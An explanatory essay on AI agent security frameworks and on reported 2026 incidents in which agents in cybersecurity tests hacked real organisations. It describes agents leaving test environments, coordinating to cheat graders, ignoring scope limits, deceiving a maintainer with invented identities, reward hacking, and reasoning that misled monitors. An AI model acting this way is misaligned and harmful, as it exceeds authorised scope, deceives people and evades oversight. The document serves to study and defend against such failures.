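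The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) describes the main challenge as "misaligned agent actions", meaning consequential actions outside the scope that the people deploying the agent intended. The causes include poor instructions, prompt injection, and small errors that build up over many steps. Under this definition, even a perfectly obedient agent can be misaligned if it obeys the wrong person. AI-safety researchers usually use "misalignment" more narrowly, so a security manager and a safety researcher could agree that it is the biggest risk but have different dangers in mind.

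The brief covers controls layer by layer, starting with training the model to prioritize its operator's instructions over text from strangers, then moving to sandboxes, limits on network access, and checks on tools. Its first general principle is to restrict what an agent can reach. It recommends caution with what the researcher Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside world. An agent with all three, such as the small firm's email agent described earlier, can read an attacker's hidden instruction, collect the data, and send it out.

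Help Net Security describes a related rule from Meta, which allows an agent to combine only two of the three without human approval. If the firm limits outgoing mail to approved addresses, a stranger can no longer get the agent to forward him the invoices. But the agent could still delete them all, because the trifecta covers data theft but not destruction.

The Frontier Model Forum and the government agencies disagree somewhat about how new the problem is. The Forum describes challenges that existing cybersecurity frameworks "were not designed to address", though it recommends several of those frameworks for infrastructure. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to handle AI security within their established frameworks instead of treating it as a separate discipline. The Forum also stresses that the people who deploy and use agents share responsibility for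 security. This is reasonable because they grant the permissions, but it is also convenient for the companies that build the models.

MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems. Its full name begins with "Adversarial Threat Landscape", and its descriptions of agents also focus on adversaries. In February, MITRE (2026) studied the open-source agent OpenClaw to find the techniques "that adversaries rely on". In May, MITRE (2026) announced more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 new mitigations and more than 20 case studies, saying that agents' independence creates "new opportunities for adversaries". ATLAS links its defences to particular techniques, so no single defence comes first for everyone.

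Since 2025, ATLAS has also graded techniques by the evidence behind them. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), "feasible" means that a technique has worked in a research setting. Higher grades are for techniques demonstrated on realistic systems or used in real attacks. These grades help teams guard against threats that resemble movie plots, because a team can check whether anyone has done what it fears. But accidents don't fit easily into a catalogue of attacks. Trend Micro pointed out in 2024 that accidental risk often comes from a weakness that is neither an ATLAS technique nor an OWASP vulnerability. OWASP's agentic list now includes such accidents under its most dramatic heading.

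### Does the label change the advice?

OWASP's advice on rogue agents is mostly measures that a team would want anyway. In *Preventing Rogue AI Agents*, software developer Will Velida goes through all seven recommendations for his side project, an assistant that answers questions about his health data. He quotes OWASP's advice to keep signed logs that nobody can alter, isolate agents and give them only the access they need, monitor them for abnormal behaviour, and be able to cut off their credentials at once. A company would take much the same steps if an employee's account were stolen.

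Velida's best protection is that all twelve of the assistant's tools can only read data. He also suggests an alert for unusual activity. One to three tool calls per message is normal, and he considers more than ten "almost certainly rogue". He had earlier worried that a model update might make the assistant call all twelve tools for every message, which would mainly increase his bill. His threshold would classify that as rogue behavior too.

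OWASP's broader recommendations are also conventional. SC Media's *OWASP guides defenders on the new risks posed by AI agents*, an article produced in partnership with OWASP, reports that they repeatedly return to software supply chain security. OWASP advises teams to keep signed lists of components, allow only approved ones, and run them in sandboxes.

The label adds something when a vendor takes it seriously. Snyk's training lesson *Rogue agents* follows a fictional agent called Indexer that maintains a company's internal search. After reading a planted memo that recommends broader coverage and treats popularity as a sign of value, Indexer starts following links to documents outside its approved collections. Other agents rely on the enlarged index. Indexer also ranks security warnings so low that nobody can find them, because few people open them, yet each of its actions is within its permissions.

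Snyk concludes that rogue agents emerge when behaviour drifts and "not when access controls fail", but its own story only partly supports this. Indexer could follow the links only because somebody had let it read far more than its approved collections, so narrower access would have stopped the first stage. Access controls wouldn't have fixed the rankings. For that, Snyk recommends regularly checking that important documents still appear in searches, and recording which other systems depend on each agent. A team thinking only about permissions might well miss these useful additions.

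These defenses don't depend on the agent having aims, however. Snyk's real-world comparison is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty update left old code running on one server. The program was neither intelligent nor under attack. Monitoring whether the system was still doing its job would have helped there too, and such monitoring is useful whether or not the software is called rogue.

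OWASP makes a strong case for treating accidents and attacks together. According to Help Net Security, OWASP argues that the permissions behind Replit's failure are the same ones an attacker would exploit through prompt injection, so one set of limits contains both.

### The AI as an insider

A different image, that of the insider, has become popular with companies that sell or use agents. Microsoft's security blog ran the headline "Agents are your newest insiders", and Snyk subtitled a lesson "Insider threats at machine speed". In October 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat advanced models like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or come under an attacker's control. The Next Web reported that he wanted an authorised person always to be able to stop a model mid-task.

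The comparison with insiders brings in useful practices from personnel security. Employers give staff only the access their jobs require, divide sensitive tasks between people, keep records of who did what, and close accounts when someone leaves. Agents need the same controls. Most of the organisations in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey had no formal process for retiring agents, so the last practice would help them. Because an insider needn't be malicious, a team can also assess what an agent can reach before considering its motives.

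The comparison with insider threats first fails on motive. Insider-threat staff watch for grievances, money troubles and sudden changes in behaviour at work. An agent can ruin a database without any of these, and Snyk notes that it gives none of the human cues that insider-threat detection usually relies on. Background checks are also a poor guide. A good employment record is some evidence of a person's honesty, but the Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may behave differently when someone is evaluating them.

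Employers also rely on punishment. An accountant who steals could lose their career and possibly go to prison. An agent has no salary to lose, and threatening to shut it down could make things worse if, as the agencies warn, some agents misrepresent their actions to avoid being shut down. A person or a company will have to answer for the harm an agent causes, and calling the agent an insider could make that easier to forget.

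Copying causes the most practical difficulty. A company with one dishonest employee can usually assume that the others are honest, but a thousand agents built on the same model may share the same flaw. Suppose a model wrongly approves 5% of fraudulent payments. A second reviewer with the same error rate but independent mistakes would reduce that to 0.25%. A second copy of the model might make exactly the same mistakes and leave it at 5%. Dividing a task between two such agents therefore doesn't protect a company as well as dividing it between two people. On the other hand, a company can test a copy thousands of times before using it, which isn't practical with an employee.

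Nadella sensibly demands a way to stop a model mid-task. This goes beyond personnel security, because a company can halt software instantly but can't do the same to an employee. Stopping a model works best if the company can also undo the half-finished task, since an agent stopped while moving a database may leave part of it in each place.

### Stories in the training data

Fiction can affect a system through people, by changing what an engineer fears or a manager buys. In 2026 Anthropic proposed that fiction about hostile AI also affects models directly, by contributing to bad behaviour when it appears in their training data. A language model first learns by predicting the next words in an enormous amount of text, including stories in which an AI fights back when someone tries to switch it off. When the model is later put in a similar situation, it may respond as the AI in those stories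 does.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) describes Anthropic's experiments on ways to reduce misbehaviour in older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act. Training on cases very similar to the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

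These results show that text, including fiction, can improve a model's behaviour, but not that hostile fiction caused the original problem, because a remedy can work whatever the cause. The advice about dilemmas was given to people, and a general lack of ethical training would explain its success at least as well as too much fiction about hostile AI in the training data.

A more direct test is to change a model's training data from the start. Tice and colleagues did this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), using fairly small language models. Adding artificial documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced their rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them. This is good evidence that writing about AI can influence AI, though the researchers wrote these documents for the experiment,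 and a few thousand novels in a much larger collection might have far less effect.

Critics of Anthropic's explanation give more weight to training methods, and one of the company's earlier experiments supports them. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), a model learned to cheat on programming tasks because cheating earned rewards. It then sabotaged safety research and cooperated with imaginary attackers, although training had rewarded neither. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it kept cheating, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

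The rewards in that experiment caused harm with no novel involved. But the instruction changed only what cheating meant, and the model had presumably learned from text that cheats tend to be bad in other ways too. Both explanations may be partly right, with rewards starting the bad behaviour and stories influencing its form. To separate them, researchers would have to give the same rewards to models trained with and without the stories.

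OWASP's list has no obvious place for the risk that a model learns bad behavior from stories about rogue AI. The supply-chain entry covers malicious or tampered-with components, and ordinary novels in the training data are neither. A firm that buys a finished model can't remove those novels from its training data. The companies that train models could leave such stories out, add more about AIs that behave well, or change which behavior they reward during training. However, a model that has never read about an AI deceiving its operators may be less useful to someone trying to catch one.

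## The 2026 test-environment incidents and the dispute over the word "rogue"

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that AI agents had attacked real companies or people during security tests. Headlines said that AI had gone rogue, but many security professionals thought the testers had made ordinary mistakes.

The tests measured how well AI models can hack. In a common format called capture the flag, an agent has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI ran the models without some of the safeguards in customers' versions to measure the models' full abilities.

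### Four disclosures

The largest incident began inside OpenAI. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) dates the first unauthorised message between the company's agents to 12 May, during a training run, and the first unintended internet access to 26 May. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May. But the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know how much the agents were communicating, so they fixed the faults they knew about and let testing resume.

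Agents then went beyond their test environment again, partly by using previously unknown software flaws. Between 10 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face reported an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and on 21 July OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. They report in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, used an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the attackers ran on an unreleased research model.

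Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the permitted way, so they looked for a way to cheat. They had already worked out how to produce the flags, but believed an automated marker would check how they had obtained them, and hoped to find clues about the marker at Hugging Face. OpenAI wasn't using any such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags days earlier and received full marks.

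OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which Anthropic published on 30 July 2026, reported three incidents in 141,006 test runs. An outside company, Irregular, had built the tests. The instructions told the model, Claude, that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open.

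Three versions of Claude were involved. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems during the hour or so it was available. An internal research model broke into another company's application, then identified its target as real and stopped. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

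Irregular also ran the test in which a Meta model hacked another company. Meta confirmed this on 5 August. Its spokesperson said a misconfiguration by Irregular had "inadvertently allowed" the model onto the internet (quoted in Willison, 2026). Meta didn't name the model, but the news site The Information identified it as Muse Spark 1.1, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026).

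AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one hacking challenge with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the worst sequence, an agent running on Mythos 5 invented several online identities and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, and no agent tried to break out of the sandbox.

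Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that OpenAI disclosed another hack by its models around the time AISI published its findings.

### The case for ordinary mistakes

Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* collects the views of several security executives. Aviv Nahum, who runs Above Security, called the incidents "preventable security mistakes" and contrasted them with "autonomous rebellion". Ram Varadarajan of Acalvio said that when safety testing depends entirely on the test environment, the weak point is the environment, not the model. Ross McKerchar of Sophos considered the OpenAI case more about containment than about an attacker, and thought that 30-year-old security fundamentals still decide the outcome.

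The laboratories' own accounts give these critics plenty of support, because they describe mundane risks that security teams have always had to deal with. Anthropic believes its incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed the open connection, although the earliest known incident took place about six months before Anthropic's review. The agents got into real companies' systems by basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords.

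OpenAI's case is harder to blame on carelessness, because the agents used previously unknown flaws. But OpenAI also made avoidable mistakes. It had monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of trouble but didn't run them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be a little generous, since OpenAI already knew about the breach when it improved its monitoring.

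The test was also faulty. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI later found that giving agents the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get could make them more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure.

Other critics object to the alarm as well as the mistakes. Snehal Antani, chief executive of Horizon3.ai, complained at the Black Hat security conference in August that the laboratories' "fear-mongering" was making knowledgeable practitioners roll their eyes. In Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests*, he describes a similar incident from 2019, in which his company's prototype got past a misconfigured firewall on his co-founder's home network and began scanning other people's systems.

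Evan Peña, who co-founded the security start-up Armadin with Kevin Mandia, told Axios that an agent tried to break out of its virtual machine during a basic test after reasoning that the flag might be accessible from outside. He called the agent "relentless".

These stories are good evidence that the behaviour isn't new, but poor evidence that misconfiguration alone explains it. Nobody had left Peña's agent a way out, and it tried to make one because it expected to find the flag outside. If practitioners have known about this since 2019, the laboratories have less excuse for being surprised, but the behaviour still needs an explanation.

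Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security argues that "rogue agent summer" has confused companies about where the danger lies, and that the issues that should scare them get the least attention. This is Schneier's complaint about movie plots applied to real events. He could be right, but showing it would require figures on how companies spent their budgets afterwards.

Most of these critics work for companies that sell security products or services, and Axios mentions a growing market of start-ups that secure AI sandboxes. Vendors can profit from advice to fix basic security problems as well as from warnings about AI rebellion. Antani's company also builds agents for defenders, so he has reason to present agents as something professionals already know how to control. These commercial interests don't make the critics wrong about the open internet connection.

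### What the mistakes leave unexplained

An open internet connection explains how an agent could reach a stranger's computer. Most software with such a connection doesn't attack anyone, so the agents' behaviour needs further explanation.

The best evidence comes from the agents' written reasoning. METR found that many of OpenAI's agents recognised that Hugging Face was outside their assignment. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server". Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. Some declined, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical". METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent tried to.

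AISI's figures support the same conclusion. The 19 unsanctioned actions came from nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%), one of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%), and none of the 44 runs with the other five models. All seven models had internet access, so access can't explain the difference. However, a less capable model might behave well only because it gives up sooner. The runs also weren't fully independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

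Some of AISI's agents had faulty instructions that led them to believe the challenge had no legitimate solution. But others misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve it properly, so AISI doesn't think the faulty instructions fully explain what happened.

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because Claude had kept describing the internet as a simulation. By 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it was attributing them to both poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. In a later assessment, Anthropic admitted that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

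The later assessment relies partly on replays, in which Anthropic's researchers restarted the models at various points in the incidents and changed the evidence they saw. When the researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged more possible harm but attacked about as often as before. It stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. In the original incident, Opus 4.7 had eventually recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. In the replays, it attacked significantly less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised this. The internal research model had stopped by itself in the original incident but went on attacking in most of its replays, so its decision to stop may have been luck.

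This is the strongest evidence that misconfiguration was not the only cause, because the researchers kept the faulty environment and varied the information the model had. It is also more persuasive because it goes against Anthropic's interest in blaming the set-up.

METR's findings call for more caution. The transcripts were so long that its investigators had to use AI agents to read most of them, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The investigators say they can't rule out that the model misled them. OpenAI also chose the dates they could examine, had the right to redact non-public information, and agreed with them to leave its safeguards out of the investigation. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI still hadn't disclosed everything.

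The most likely explanation for the agents' persistence is badly designed training tasks. This fault is also mundane compared with a film plot, even if it can produce an agent that acts like a villain. Models earn rewards for completing tasks during training, and some tasks accidentally reward cheating. OpenAI found that attempts to probe off-limits files and systems became more common over one of the training runs behind its research model, and that the training had reinforced them. Anthropic tested this directly by training a model on 80 tasks with known loopholes. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other organisations' systems. Anthropic's public models didn't behave as badly in the same simulations.

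### Did the agents have goals of their own?

Most of these agents were rogue in the broad sense, since they acted against the wishes of the people responsible for them. In the narrower sense, a rogue AI has a goal of its own. Anthropic found no sign of such a goal in its incidents, and AISI thinks its agents were trying to complete the challenge. Someone quoted by Fortune (2026) objected to the phrase "going rogue" on these grounds, saying that Anthropic's agents were doing "exactly what human beings told them to do".

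That is too generous to the agents. It fits the start of Anthropic's tests reasonably well, because Claude had instructions to hack and no limits on where it could do so. It fits poorly with OpenAI's case, where the instructions allowed only one method of attack, and with AISI's, where nobody told the agent to deceive anyone.

Several of OpenAI's agents also gave up their chance of passing the test to run risky experiments that might help other agents cheat. One reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." OpenAI says that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and pursued whatever might be useful to the group. An OpenAI researcher told METR's investigators that earlier training to cooperate with other agents could explain this, but the investigators didn't look into it.

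Whether the group's aim was the agents' own goal is partly a matter of definition. Nobody assigned it to them, but it arose from the test they were given and remained a plan to cheat on it. The agents resembled students cheating together on an exam much more than Skynet. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to investigate the "motives" behind serious incidents. That seems reasonable even for people who dislike the word, because an agent that attacks to pass a test needs different training from one that attacks because another agent asked it to.

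The organisations involved also have interests in this dispute. Meta's spokesperson blamed a contractor for the error. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for the world as well as for itself, which is true but also spreads the responsibility and makes the model sound powerful. AISI wrote that it exists to uncover precisely this kind of behaviour. METR's investigators acknowledged that they depend on good relations with AI companies and that not wanting to discourage future investigations had affected some of their editorial decisions, although they stand by their conclusions.

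### Breaking in and breaking out

Part of the dispute arises because people use "rogue" for very different events. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* compares two headlines about the incident. OpenAI's, about partnering with Hugging Face "to address security incident", omits who caused it. In the BBC's, OpenAI's AI "went rogue", with no mention that this happened during a test.

"Escape" has caused more confusion than "rogue" because it is a factual description that is sometimes false. Nolan (2026) wrote that Anthropic had said its models "broke out" of an isolated environment, but Anthropic had said that the models used an open path. In a letter to Meta, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote that its model "gained unauthorized internet access", but Meta's spokesperson had said that a contractor's mistake allowed the access. Simonnet, in *The Rise of Rogue AI Agents*, reports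 that agents at four organisations "escaped", then explains that only one case was a genuine sandbox escape and that two involved internet access left open.

Even sceptics use the imagery of rogue AI. Goncalves De Oliviera's *What do the latest “rogue AI” security incidents mean for businesses?* urges readers to doubt the story that models have gone rogue, under a heading that begins "Jail break". Scientific American titled its article on AISI's exercise *AI agents went rogue again*, although no agent escaped from the sandbox, and CPO Magazine appears to have illustrated the same exercise with a red robot. A reporter for Fortune (2026) compared a printout of Hugging Face's own report to a "strange, stapled sci-fi novel".

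In October 2026 the AI-safety researcher Oliver Sourbut offered a more useful vocabulary, dividing such events into breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. In the ordinary sense of these words, an agent breaks in when it enters a system it has no right to use, and breaks out when it gets outside the environment meant to hold it. A full escape would presumably mean that its operators could no longer stop it, for example because it was running a copy of itself elsewhere. Insider infiltration suggests the abuse of a trusted position.

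OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and then broke into other systems. They didn't fully escape, since the company could still stop their runs once it knew about them. Their later takeover of an OpenAI research cluster partly resembles insider infiltration, because they were already running on the company's own systems. However, they gained their new powers by hacking, not because anyone trusted them with sensitive work.

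Anthropic's models broke into systems without first having to escape confinement, and so did Meta's, if its spokesperson's account is right. AISI's agents neither escaped nor broke in, since they had permission to be online and their most serious attacks failed. The agent that used invented identities came closest to attempting infiltration, because it was trying to win a stranger's trust. In the AI-box role-plays, the AI persuades its keeper to let it out, but this agent was already online and tried to use persuasion to get into somebody else's software.

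| Incident | Ordinary weakness | What the model did | What "rogue" and "escape" reveal or hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Flawed shared software, impossible tasks, no monitoring of reasoning, missed warnings | Agents pooled their work, recognised that the attack was out of scope, and mostly continued | "Escape" is accurate. "Rogue" conveys the disobedience but hides the missing monitors |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | Open internet connection and a fictional target with a real company's name | Recognised a real company and assumed it was a permitted target | "Escape" is false. "Rogue" hides the lack of any stated limits |
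| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Open internet connection | Explained away evidence that the internet was real | "Escape" is false. "Rogue" conveys a recklessness that "misconfiguration" hides |
| Anthropic, research model | Open internet connection | Attacked a real company, then stopped | Both words hide the fact that it stopped |
| Meta | Open internet connection | Exploited a flaw in another company's system | "Escape" hides the contractor's error. Too little is public to judge "rogue" |
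| AISI | Internet access without live monitoring, and some faulty instructions | Invented identities and tried to deceive a maintainer | "Escape" is false. "Rogue" fits the deception but hides the permissive set-up |

A security team can act on the second column immediately. The third column is more useful for deciding how much to trust the next model, which will run in an environment with different mistakes.

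### What changed afterwards

Most of the new defences are mundane, and an experienced administrator would have suggested many of them without having heard of a rogue agent. Anthropic now asks partners who test unreleased models with reduced safeguards to run hacking tests without internet access by default, to verify this before every test, and to confirm that each task has a solution. OpenAI is separating risky work from the internet and from its other systems, so that one compromised service doesn't expose the rest. AISI now requires a reason for granting internet access and is adding finer controls on where agents can connect.

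The easiest change is to the wording of instructions. Anthropic wants testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The old wording described the environment, and when that description turned out to be false, Claude could take it as evidence that the internet it had found was a simulation. The new wording clearly prohibits access even if someone leaves the connection open.

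Other changes make sense only if the agent's behaviour is part of the problem. OpenAI now requires monitoring of capable models' reasoning during training and tests in which they use tools. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI also wants its training to reward models for stopping when a task is broken, and to teach them to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. It paused some training of models meant for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August, a bigger response than a misconfigured server alone would seem to warrant.

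Real AIs sometimes need help stopping, which fictional ones rarely do. Anthropic's version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. A supported way to report that a task is impossible would have been a defence that took little effort to provide, but anyone who pictures the agent as a prisoner longing for freedom is unlikely to think of it.

Some measures do resemble those in films. Anthropic asks partners to have the model try to break out of the sandbox before testing begins, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. OpenAI hopes eventually to have systems that shut down dangerous activity without waiting for a person. But OpenAI's main difficulty in July was that for days nobody there knew there was anything to shut down, whereas in films the difficulty is usually that the machine resists being shut down.

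When Anthropic ran one set of new monitors on the old transcripts, they missed what Mythos 5 had done because its written reasoning convinced them that nothing real was under attack. The AI-box players would have recognised this weakness. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, did catch this kind of behaviour. Anyone who uses one AI to watch another therefore has to deal with persuasion, even when the watched AI isn't trying to persuade anyone.

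The incidents didn't prompt all of this work. Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy as part of an effort that began in April, when it decided that its risks were growing faster than its defences. Its general threat model was sensible, but by the company's own account the effort overlooked its safety evaluations, especially those run by other companies.

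It is too early to say how well the changes work. In Anthropic's simulated version of one test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The newer models always stated first, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so they might behave differently on the real internet. In late September, AISI reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra attacked software supply chains without authorisation more often in simulations than the company's earlier models had. Better training evidently isn't yet a substitute for cutting off internet access during tests.

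Some of the work on containment could have started earlier. A Harvard researcher whose group published a 2025 paper on making sandboxes harder to break out of told the Harvard Gazette (*When AI goes rogue*, 2026) that some people had objected at the time that the group was guarding against a "sci-fi" event. This is one person's recollection, and it doesn't show that any laboratory rejected a defence for that reason. But it is a rare first-hand report of science fiction affecting how people judged a security threat, in this case by making them take a real weakness less seriously.
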